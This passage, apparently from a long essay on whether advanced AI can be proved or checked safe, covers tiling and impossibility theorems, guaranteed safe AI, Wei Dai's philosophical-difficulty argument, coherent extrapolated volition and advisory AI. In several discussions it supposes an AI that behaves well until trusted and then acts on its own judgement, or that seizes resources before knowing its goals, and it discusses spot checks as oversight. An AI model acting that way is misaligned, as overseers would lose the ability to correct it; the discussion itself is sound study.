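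The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches and say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice. Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that a property lasts, so designers would still have to show that the property was worth preserving.

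MIRI has since turned from this research to calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Other researchers have returned to part of the idea. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposes that programs able to rewrite themselves should have to supply a proof with each change. She thinks progress in verification and in language models makes this worth another look. As long as the program that checks the proofs stays fixed and outside the AI's reach, people can decide whether to rely on it, and the AI does not have to prove its own logic reliable. The obstacle returns if the AI is allowed to replace the checker too.

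### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Some writers believe that mathematics rules out proving a design safe before it runs. They most often have in mind a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which lies behind the limit on inspection that Yudkowsky described in 2006. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No single method can tell for every program whether it has such a property.

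No method can always tell whether a program will ever open a certain floodgate. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program *P* ever stops. One could write a second program that simulates *P* and opens the gate if the simulation ends, then use the method to check whether this second program ever opens the gate. But Alan Turing proved that no method can tell whether a program stops for all programs.

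Engineers can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by choosing a program they can prove things about, as the designers of multiplying chips do. Suppose a neural network recommends a drug dose, and a few lines of ordinary code then replace any number above 5 milligrams with 5. Anyone who reads those lines can prove that the device never gives more than 5 milligrams at a time, without understanding the network. Proofs are not always this easy. Nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that a large network will give good advice about the climate, although Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

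Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a different reason for doubting that verification can ever provide certainty. Any person or program that checks a proof may make mistakes, so another must check the checker, and so on without end. The argument is correct, and it applies to every mathematical proof. In practice, the checking can stop at a program small enough for many people to read, running on hardware they have tested in other ways. Some doubt remains, but for most decisions it will be far smaller than the doubt about whether the proof's assumptions are true.

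### The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan

A more recent impossibility result seems to bear directly on trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that no AI system can have all three properties in their title, as they define them. The definitions are strict:

- An AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by replying "don't know".
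- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it behaves partly at random, it must have no chance at all of answering wrongly.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may have a proof of this, or good test results, or they may simply be mistaken.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

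The proof uses a program that refers to itself. In the simplest version, the task of the AI, *A*, is to report whether a given program always stops, and *A* always gives a definite response after a finite time. The program *G* queries *A* about whether *G* itself always stops. *G* then runs forever if *A* answers yes, and stops at once if *A* gives any other response.

If *A* returned "yes", it would be wrong, because *G* would then run for ever. An accurate *A* therefore never returns "yes", which means that *G* always stops. People who trust *A* can use this short proof to conclude that *G* stops, but *A* can never return that answer. *A* therefore lacks human-level reasoning as defined, because it fails to solve a problem that people can solve.

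The people's proof that *G* stops depends on their trust in *A*. Someone who doubted *A* could conclude only that *G* stops if *A* is accurate. The agent faced a similar limit with its successor, because Löb's theorem prevented it from dropping that condition when it reasoned about its own system.

Panigrahy and Sharan argue that teaching *A* the right answer about *G* would not repair it, because this produces a new system, for which the same recipe yields a new troublesome program. The argument also applies to the kinds of property in Rice's theorem, such as whether a program ever enters a state someone has defined as harmful, provided that *A* itself always stops and does not trigger the property just by running.

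Letting *A* give probabilities does not help much either. Suppose its stated probability that a program will stop need only be within 0.25 of the true value. If *A* always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which *A* always abstains.

One version of the theorem concerns time. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that queries *A* on whether the program will run for longer than *T* steps, and stops immediately if *A* answers yes. A quick yes would be false, so an accurate *A* cannot answer until almost *T* steps have passed. People who trust *A* can therefore prove in a few lines that the program does not stop within *T* steps. If *T* is the number of steps the AI can perform in thirty days, people could answer in minutes a question that the AI could not answer for a month.

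The theorem is not a serious barrier to useful AI. Under its definitions, a system that gave one wrong answer in a billion would not be accurate, and one that outperformed every living scientist but stayed silent about *G* would not have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result describes the worst case and that systems could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. More speculatively, they suggest that general-purpose systems may sometimes face problems that refer to the system itself.

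The theorem has a rather mild consequence for the plan to prove a design safe. A system that people had proved accurate would have to answer "don't know" to some questions they could answer themselves. The climate theory in the thirty-day example is not obviously such a question, and the theorem gives no reason to think the AI would have to be wrong or silent about it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) revived the hope of proof in a different form. Its seventeen authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want AI systems to meet the kind of standard society already expects of aircraft and nuclear power plants. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

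MIRI had looked for the principles behind any reliable agent. The newer proposal starts with a particular system and a particular use, and has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says.

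Ideally the guarantee is a formal proof. It may also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing power. The AI itself can remain a black box, like the network that recommended drug doses.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model in levels. At level 1, the model is an opaque neural network that has learned to simulate the world. At level 2, AI generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether the AI gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts examine the models in full. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it correctly simplifies the basic laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The limit of 5 milligrams is close to level 5 as long as it applies only to the number the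 program sends to the pump. Proving that the pump delivers that amount would require a world model.

### A valid proof about the wrong river

A hypothetical example shows what such a guarantee covers. An AI controls a reservoir's gates and tries to produce as much electricity as possible. Nobody understands how it decides. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 metres, the height of the dam.

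According to the world model, the river can raise the water by at most 2 metres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 3 metres an hour. The engineers add one rule. At the start of each hour, a separate device measures the water level. If it is 95 metres or more, the device opens the gates fully for that hour, regardless of the AI's instructions. Otherwise the AI controls the gates.

The proof has two cases. If an hour starts with the water below 95 metres, the water rises by at most 2 metres during that hour, even if the AI keeps the gates shut, and so stays below 97. If an hour starts with the water between 95 and 97 metres, the gates are open and the level falls by at least 1 metre. The water therefore never reaches 97 metres, and the specification holds with 3 metres to spare. The proof covers every decision the AI could make, so nobody has to check any of them.

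Then an exceptional storm brings in enough water to raise the level by 5 metres an hour. Even with the gates fully open, the level rises by 2 metres an hour, so if it was at 96 metres when the storm began, it reaches the top of the dam in two hours. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the proof relied on a false claim about the river.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof remains safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of a storm that the model doesn't cover is one in a million each hour. The guarantee then holds for a year (8,760 hours) with probability at least 99.1%, and for ten years with probability at least 91.6%.

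The figure for ε has to come from outside the proof. One in a million per hour means about one such storm every 114 years, and engineers with sixty years of rainfall records could not establish that from the records alone. They would also need to understand what causes the storms and whether the climate is changing. They still have to check their beliefs about the river, even though the proof means they don't have to check the AI's decisions.

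The engineers could instead make the model more cautious by letting the river raise the water by up to 5 metres an hour. The proof then fails, because the gates can lower it by only 3. If the engineers learn this before the dam is built, they can add a larger spillway. But fewer designs pass each time the model allows for more possibilities, and none would pass if it allowed for everything.

### Can anyone write down the world?

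Rivers and gates are simple compared with an economy or a climate. One objection is that the world is too complicated, and in places too chaotic, for any model to be accurate enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which researchers used a computer program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the board's apparently relevant features would not have found this solution. Soares and Fallenstein used the case to argue that tests are not enough, but it counts equally against relying on a proof about a simplified model of the board.

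Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model justifies. Second, they argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. Third, every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

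The last reply is right about explicit assumptions. An engineer who reads "at most 2 metres an hour" can ask where the number came from, but a record of good behaviour does not show what that behaviour depended on. The argument from dangerous AIs is weaker. An AI might have an accurate model that no person could understand, so experts could not examine it. It might also do great damage without an accurate model, just as a poor driver can cause a crash without being able to predict traffic.

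People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works well for a self-driving car that must stop whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road. It is less promising for an AI that advises governments, because people can respond to advice in so many ways that there may be no recommendation the proof can cover in every case.

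The specification is also hard to write. Suppose the designers want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible, if not impossible, to write out everything an operator intends in a form a machine can use, even for simple tasks. They hoped that AIs would learn from examples what people value.

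Guaranteed safe AI does not require a complete account of human values. A specification can set limits on a few serious harms, as the height of the dam did, and leave everything else open. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the AI has no reason to keep pushing towards an extreme. Such specifications should make disasters rarer when people can describe them in advance, but they offer less protection against harms that nobody thought to list.

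The successes they cite come from narrower settings, including controllers that keep drones within a safe region, robots that avoid collisions, and software for medical devices. Dalrymple went on to develop the approach as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The most important result for the argument here would be a guarantee about a world model that AI had produced and that people could examine much faster than they could have built it.

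### A proof for the thirty-day example

Suppose the AI backs its advice with a formal proof that the intervention will prevent the collapse and that no region will lose more than a tenth of its harvest. A small program confirms every step within a day. The governments now know that the AI made no mistake in deriving its plan from its theory.

But the world model in this proof is the new theory of the climate, which the leading scientists need two years to check. The proof would save them only the work of checking the calculations that lead from the theory to the plan. If those calculations made up half of the two years, they would still need a year. The governments could also ask for the safety proof of the AI's design, if one existed. It might assure them that the AI was honest and had not changed its aims, but not that its theory was true.

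A more modest proof might help the governments more. Suppose the intervention spreads long-lasting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Established physics limits how much sunlight a given quantity of particles can reflect. If scientists could use this to calculate an upper limit on the cooling, the governments would have a limit on one part of their possible loss that didn't depend on the AI's theory. If that reduced the greatest loss they had to fear from 999 times the gain to nine times, they would need to be only 90% sure of the theory instead of 99.9%. Scientists could well do the calculation within a month. It would leave out changes in rainfall and the effects on living things, which are much harder to limit from basic physics and might be the greater danger.

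Someone also has to choose the limit of a tenth of the harvest. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose such limits by collective deliberation. Governments could begin that work years before any emergency, without knowing what the AI will propose. If they have not, they will have to decide within the thirty days how much one region may lose for the sake of another, because the proof cannot settle that question.

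## Leaving the philosophical questions to the AI

A proof cannot settle what limit to set on harvest losses, and an AI that shaped the whole long-run future would face many more such questions. Wei Dai thinks these questions could spoil the outcome even if nothing else about the AI goes wrong.

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-run future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions very hard. Some are ethical, such as whether a larger population is better than a happier one. Others concern the mind, such as whether people who continued their lives as computer programs would still have experiences. If they would, deleting a billion of these programs would be a massacre, but otherwise a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. Still others belong to decision theory, the study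 of how to choose well, such as whether to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Philosophers have no agreed test for answers to any of these questions.

People have always lived with unanswered philosophical questions, but they have been able to change their minds. Countries that once permitted slavery later abolished it. A powerful AI could take away that ability by acting on a mistaken answer everywhere and permanently.

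Dai lists five ways things might still go well. People could solve the philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers, program in a method of solving them, or have the AI learn philosophy from people. Other writers had suggested halting technological progress for a very long period of reflection, or building AIs that obey their users and protect them until they work out the answers. He thinks each would be hard to achieve without something going wrong, because developers compete and people are bad at coordinating.

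One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had claimed only that nobody had thought of an easy way, and that repeated failure to find one is some evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter granted this but pointed out that Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to particle physics for years because of a mathematical inconsistency in it. The theory of light and electrons that uses this approach still has the inconsistency, yet it became the most precise theory in physics. The commenter suggested that adequate progress on AI might likewise be possible with the philosophy unfinished. However, physicists could measure how well their theory worked before they understood why, and nobody has a comparable way to measure success in ethics.

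Another commenter asked how good the future has to be, and suggested that people might need only modest philosophical progress for their descendants to live happily, and a complete philosophy only for the best possible future. Dai thought there was a significant chance of this, but did not want to rely on it. Given that concession, the argument gives people a reason to put more effort into philosophy, since they might lose a great deal of value without it, but it does not show that they are doomed unless they finish.

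### Philosophy's record

Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2010 paper on catastrophic risks with Yudkowsky, expected a well-run Friendly AI team to adopt "very high standards of proof" and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai (2013) asked how any team could meet such standards. He took what forecasters call the outside view, predicting how a project will go from the record of similar projects. For example, a family that expects to finish its new kitchen in a month would check that estimate against how long other kitchens took.

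Dai saw many steps in the right direction in philosophy, but virtually no significant problem solved so fully that philosophers agree on the answer. A design for a Friendly AI contains many philosophical assumptions, and some of them would become final whether or not the designers intended it. Given philosophy's record, the designers should expect several of their assumptions to be wrong.

Philosophy's record of solving problems may look worse than it is, because solved problems tend to leave the field. Galileo and Newton saw their work as part of philosophy, and people now call it physics. Dai answered that the problems that left were mostly ones whose proposed solutions people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in designing a Friendly AI do not look like that. This seems right about most of ethics. But people cannot always tell in advance which problems will have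 checkable solutions, and a few questions on his list may yet become scientific.

Yudkowsky also replied that he expected the answer to a hard philosophical problem to fit on a page once people had cleared up the confusion. He added that most philosophers who argue about free will think so differently from him that their failures are weak evidence about his chances. Dai pointed out that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, mathematicians have long wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

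Nobody knows how to justify a philosophical answer the way a proof justifies a theorem. Dai thought the best anyone could do was to gain confidence slowly, by looking for faults and better alternatives and failing to find them. He cited utilitarianism and the standard theory of rational choice, whose originators missed problems that others found later. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would get an answer wrong and believe it was right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

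Checking a moral theory for faults has no natural end. The scientists would expect to know whether the climate theory is correct after two years of work, but philosophers who spent two years looking for faults in the moral theory would know only that they had not found a decisive one yet.

### What people would have chosen after longer thought

Christiano saw no reason why a good outcome should require people to solve hard philosophical problems first, and he asked Dai to name one that they must solve before human-level AI arrives. Dai said he could not name one specific problem because it depends on the AI's design, and each design he knew of involves hard problems of its own. Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that there are usually many ways to achieve something, so it takes a strong argument to show that every way faces the same kind of obstacle.

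Christiano proposed building AIs that pursue the outcomes people would have pursued if they had thought longer. Such an AI could leave its owners in control and able to make further choices. It would not need the true theory of consciousness, as long as it acted so that people who had thought longer would agree it had basically followed their wishes. Christiano considered whether they would agree to be an empirical question, hard to test but unlike the questions on which philosophers have been stuck.

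Dai replied that "thought longer" itself needs a definition. Someone who spends ten years thinking in a monastery may reach a different conclusion than she would have after ten years in parliament. "In control" is no easier to define, since any advanced AI will influence which options people have and which they choose. Christiano said that people have to trust some process of reflection with or without AI, and that they can often achieve something without defining it formally. Neither point reassured Dai, who answered that people would have far more time without AI to decide how they ought to reflect. He also noted that whether a program contains security holes is an empirical question, but one that is hard to test and that programmers have not handled well.

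Christiano is right that people often succeed without definitions. Parents raise honest children without being able to define honesty. But they find out fairly soon when a child has lied, whereas directly testing what people would think after fifty years of reflection takes fifty years. His proposal is most convincing where the AI can put off the hard questions and keep people's options open in the meantime, but it helps less with decisions that close those options.

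### Programming in the answers

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Dai had already examined three designs in more detail. He called the simplest "normative AI". Its builders solve the philosophical problems themselves and write the solutions into the machine.

The builders would have to check every answer and also check that their list of questions was complete. Dai thought the second task was worse, because it means anticipating every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. He could foresee some of them, such as those that arise when agents can be copied. Suppose the builders decide that every person should have one vote. The rule fails if someone makes a thousand copies of herself the day before an election. Builders who had never thought of copying would not know that their answer was incomplete.

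### Borrowing a philosopher's mind

Dai's second design, "black-box metaphilosophical AI", uses human philosophers to answer the questions, though its builders do not understand how philosophical reasoning works. Metaphilosophy is the study of what such reasoning is and what makes it succeed. For instance, the AI might predict what a particular philosopher would conclude after long thought and act on that conclusion. People would have to check that they had chosen suitable philosophers and that the AI had predicted their conclusions correctly.

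Dai doubted that they could test such a system safely. He thought predicting a philosopher's considered judgement would take superhuman ability. Testers would learn little from a weak version's poor answers, and a strong version might cause a disaster before it became any good at philosophy.

A participant who had proposed designs of this type disagreed. He thought an AI of merely human ability could follow a simple policy of gathering resources, keeping the user in control of them and doing nothing the user would find terrible. He asked Dai to imagine being the AI, with a superintelligent alien of very different values as his overseer. Dai thought he would serve the aliens well enough until they trusted him enough to make him cleverer than they were. He might then decide that he understood their values well enough to act without asking, and be subtly and disastrously wrong. His good conduct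 before the upgrade would not have warned them. The other participant thought that a slightly less clever version of the AI would normally notice such a flaw before a cleverer one could be misled by it or exploit it. That is plausible for honest mistakes, but it relies on the weaker version to report what it notices.

They also discussed how much caution would slow the AI's development. When the AI invents an improvement to itself, a careful overseer will want an explanation she can follow. Dai estimated that producing the explanation and waiting for her to absorb it could easily take more time and effort than the invention, so careless rivals would get ahead. The other participant suggested spot checks. If the overseer examines one improvement in 10,000, each check can take a hundred times as much time and effort as the improvement and still add only 1% to the average.

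Spot checks on an AI's proposals work like ticket inspections on trains. Passengers who might meet an inspector on any journey have a reason to buy a ticket every time, and an AI that seeks approval has a reason to make every proposal fit for inspection. However, spot checks work by influencing a long series of decisions, so they do little for a single irreversible one.

Dai wrote that time pressure, from an AI race or something else, would be basically the only reason to give a black-box design superhuman abilities. The other participant agreed in a sense, and said that without such pressure it would be safest to start with a lot of human thinking and no AI at all.

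### A goal that the AI cannot yet read

One reader of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* suggested a way to avoid having to finish the philosophy by the deadline. The builders could give the AI a goal that it can't work out at first, such as doing whatever a certain program eventually recommends. The program would contain emulated people (detailed software copies of human brains) who study moral philosophy for as long as they need.

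An executor who may not open a will for ten years does not know who inherits the house, but he knows he should not let it burn down. The AI would likewise have a reason to protect the program, fend off rivals and gather resources before it knew what they were for.

People would then have to check that the AI really treats the program's output as its goal. They could test this with simple programs whose output they already know. They would also have to check that the emulated philosophers would stay sane and honest over a very long time. The reader thought people could test this in ordinary ways once the technology existed. Dai found it hard to believe that something so complicated would work on the first attempt, and expected cruder forms of AI to arrive before accurate copies of brains.

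The reader himself saw another danger, that an AI that does not yet know what it values might use the Earth as raw material. He wanted the goal to mention the present state of the Earth so that the AI would have a reason to record that state before changing it. Most people would prefer an AI that left the planet alone, but to get one, the builders would have to write at least that much of the answer into the goal from the start.

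### Writing philosophy as an algorithm

The builders of a "white-box metaphilosophical AI" would understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it out as an algorithm. They could then check one method instead of every answer it produces, as a logician checks the rules of a proof system rather than each theorem that follows from them.

Dai thought this might be the most promising design. Few people have tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there is no strong evidence that it is beyond human ability. Builders could also increase the system's computing power slowly and see whether its philosophy improved. Still, he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin. The gradual test also works only if the builders can tell better philosophy from worse. They may be able to do so while the system is weaker than they are, but this becomes doubtful at about the point where they would start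 to need its help.

A commenter doubted that such an algorithm could exist separately from human values. His example was the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population whose lives are excellent. The British philosopher Derek Parfit derived it from assumptions that many people find plausible. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a way to avoid it because it seemed wrong to them, not because logic required them to. An algorithm that did philosophy as people do would therefore need to contain their values, which are among the things it is supposed to discover.

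This is a good objection, but it may not rule out the idea. People can understand a statistical method even though it does not contain the measurements that a scientist puts into it. An algorithm for philosophy could perhaps take people's moral reactions as data in the same way. Its builders would still have to decide which reactions to treat as evidence and which as prejudice, and philosophers disagree about that too.

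Dai's own preference in 2013 was to make people considerably more intelligent before anyone attempted any of the three designs.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for referring such questions back to people is older than Dai's classification, and comes closest to his black-box design. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would wish for if they had improved in four ways:

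- They would know more, as Fred would if he had seen inside the boxes.
- They would think faster, so that they noticed what another week's thought would have shown them.
- They would be more like the people they want to be. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.
- They would have "grown up farther together", because people's views also develop through contact with other people.

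Yudkowsky imagined the AI building a model of each person's mind, in whatever detail the task required. It would then estimate what the person would think after learning new facts, reflecting for a year or maturing for fifty years. He introduced three rough measures of how far to rely on such an estimate. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

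The wishes of different people cohere where many of them strongly agree and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can grasp today, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might well stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the results were too chaotic to interpret, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

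He revised some of this within two days of writing it, and came to think that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting design. By then he saw the whole procedure as a first step, meant mainly for finding out what procedure people would want instead. The programmers would not have to get everything right, as long as the first version was good enough to be used to find a replacement.

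People would have to check that the procedure extrapolates what they want. Yudkowsky warned that its name doesn't guarantee this, since someone could give the same name to a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Fred can check an extrapolation that stays close to his current wishes, because he will agree with it as soon as he sees the diamond. When the extrapolation goes far beyond them, he can't tell his own extrapolated wish from the plant's. The check therefore works best on questions that Fred could nearly have answered without the procedure.

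### The last judge

Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" see the predicted outcome before the AI became unstoppable. The programmers might appoint someone tolerant and broad-minded, who could approve or reject the outcome but not ask for changes. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who adjusted the outcome to their own taste would in effect be taking over the world, whereas switching the AI off would leave humanity no worse off.

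Yudkowsky saw how hard the judge's task would be. An American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but horrified by interracial marriage. He thought even an excellent future was certain to include something that would horrify people today, so the judge's horror would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which the majority agrees to let infants develop however their own minds take them, so they never become human adults. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the justifications from moral philosophy and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular outcome, but he said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

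The judge faces the original checking problem again, with less information and more at stake, and one answer from him might add little. Suppose that half of the outcomes a project could produce are good. The judge rejects 40% of the good ones because they horrify him, and approves 20% of the bad ones because they come with excellent arguments. Three quarters of the outcomes he approves are then good, so his approval raises the probability of a good future from 50% to 75%. This is a real gain, but far from enough for a decision that nobody can reverse.

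Repeated attempts would make a bad launch more likely. With one attempt, the project has a 10% chance of launching a bad future and a 30% chance of launching a good one. If it can revise the procedure after each refusal and try up to three times, and each version is as likely to be good as the one before, those chances rise to almost 20% and 59%. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers three attempts, and he thought a team that needed more was incompetent.

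He did not settle whether a judge would be necessary. His general rule was to trust nothing until it works better than you do, and he wanted the programmers to establish that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. That would be easy to confirm when the AI pointed out errors that the programmers then recognised. If the programmers and the AI still disagreed after discussion, the programmers would need another way to find out who was right.

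Yudkowsky was also reluctant to let people see the AI's reasoning. He guessed that a working system that argued with people, or even displayed its thinking, would harm them, because they might consult it instead of developing their own philosophies. That independence is worth protecting, but if the AI doesn't show its reasoning, people lose one of the few things they could have examined.

He particularly worried that if 80% of people turned out to have selfish volitions, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He nevertheless refused to write a bill of rights into the design, because he expected that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He wanted to avoid building in such mistakes, which he saw as the fault of what Dai much later called "normative AI", but as a result nothing in the design forbids the majority from excluding the minority.

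### Whether AI could learn to do philosophy

Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was more hopeful than Dai. In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he said he was most optimistic that AIs that accept correction from people would "just work". In that scenario, the people in charge would care about the philosophical questions, and the AIs would help answer them. He stressed that he was very uncertain.

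Dai objected that the AI's help might change what people value. In a fast-moving world, such an AI would have to ask its overseer about many unfamiliar matters, and those questions might corrupt her judgement. A theory of philosophical reasoning could help the AI tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Some researchers hope to make the same distinction by having AIs argue against each other. Shah suggested that the AI could help people work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back its risky questions until the theory was ready, though that is possible only if the questions can wait.

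Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself part of philosophy. If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI will probably not help much with it either, at least compared with how much it speeds up technology. Shah saw no argument for this. He thought people are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering, but he called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai then replied that customers pay for technical ability, so developers may spend far more on that than on philosophical skill.

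In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs is bound to lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Developers can often train a model in those fields on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but an essay on the moral status of animals cannot be marked that way.

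The interview also covered what Dai calls "illegible problems", which Forethought describes as crucially important issues that almost nobody is aware of. Poor philosophical judgement in an AI could easily be one. A company that knows its model writes insecure code has a reason to delay the release, but it has no such reason if the model reasons badly about ethics and no one in charge has noticed. Solving the visible problems may even lead the company to release the model sooner.

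The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He accepts that people generally cannot verify the answers to philosophical questions, and he does not think good AI philosophy is guaranteed, but he sees reasons to expect it. One natural reason for hope is that language models learn from most of the philosophy that people have published. People also learn philosophy without an answer key, by reading arguments, trying out their own and hearing objections, and a model can do something similar with feedback from human readers. It may also carry over habits of careful reasoning from subjects where its trainers can check the answers.

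Relying on that feedback could also make the goal of an AI that people accept conflict with the goal of one that is good at philosophy. People reward answers they find convincing, and a correct answer in ethics may at first seem absurd. Another 2026 discussion at Forethought raised the possibility that people would select against moral reasoning that struck them as weird and so lock in something mediocre. Slave-owners who trained an AI to avoid conclusions that shocked them would probably have ended up with one that defended slavery. But if trainers reward strange conclusions, they lose one of their few defences against an AI whose values have gone wrong.

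The same discussion covered whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since they would be judging work beyond their own level. One idea was to give AIs different principles for forming beliefs and see whether their conclusions converge. Agreement would mean much less if the AIs had all learned from the same books and similar human raters than if they had really started from different places.

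### A moral theory in thirty days

Suppose now that the AI's climate science is entirely conventional and scientists can confirm its forecast within a week. The intervention will deprive 40 million living people of their farmland and save 400 million people from the same loss about a century from now. The AI recommends going ahead because of a new moral theory, under which a loss matters equally whenever it happens.

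Experts needed two years to check the climate theory, so extending the deadline from thirty days to two years would have been enough. There is no comparable figure for the moral theory. Two years would give philosophers time to find some of its faults, but they might well still disagree at the end.

But the governments may not need to judge the whole theory. The intervention prevents ten times as many losses as it causes. If only the numbers matter, it is worth doing as long as a loss a century from now counts for more than a tenth of a loss today. Some people think that later losses count for less, by a fixed percentage each year. At 2% a year, a loss in a hundred years counts for about 14% of a present one, and the intervention is still worthwhile. At 3%, it counts for about 5%, and the intervention does more harm than good. So the governments have to decide whether the right rate is above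 or below roughly 2.3%. Anyone who already accepts a rate of 1% can support the plan without accepting the AI's theory.

Other moral views do not depend on the rate. Someone who believes that governments must never take people's land without their consent will reject the plan however many people it saves. The governments could try to meet this objection by offering the 40 million people new land and asking them to agree. If most agreed, the plan would be acceptable on more moral views, and the governments would depend less on the AI's theory being true. Christiano had something close to this in mind when he said that people can find ways around philosophical problems they have not solved.

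The AI might also report that the governments would accept its theory if they thought about it for fifty years. The governments could test this kind of prediction on a small scale by asking the AI to forecast what a panel of citizens will conclude about some other moral question after two weeks of discussion. Correct forecasts would be encouraging, but they would show only that the AI can predict the results of two weeks of thought. Emulated philosophers who thought a thousand times faster than ordinary people could fit 82 years of reflection into the thirty days. Their opinion would be much more considered, but the governments would still have to decide by the deadline whether to trust it.

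## Building an AI that only gives advice

The AI in the thirty-day example cannot begin the intervention itself, and the governments are free to refuse. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that developers should build advanced AI to work roughly this way, and that a Friendly AI acting on its own goal would be far more dangerous. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute.

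### A theory that nobody has tried out

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had succeeded in everything it planned. It had a formal argument that its AI's goal was Friendly, it believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Even then, he thought switching the AI on had a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause.

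Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptography researchers have often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky thought the comment understated the risks. The programmers might give the AI exactly the goal they intended and discover that it was catastrophic. The AI might also have a faulty picture of the world, which they would discover only after it had made large changes. He was most troubled by the idea of betting everything on a complicated theory with no experiment to correct it.

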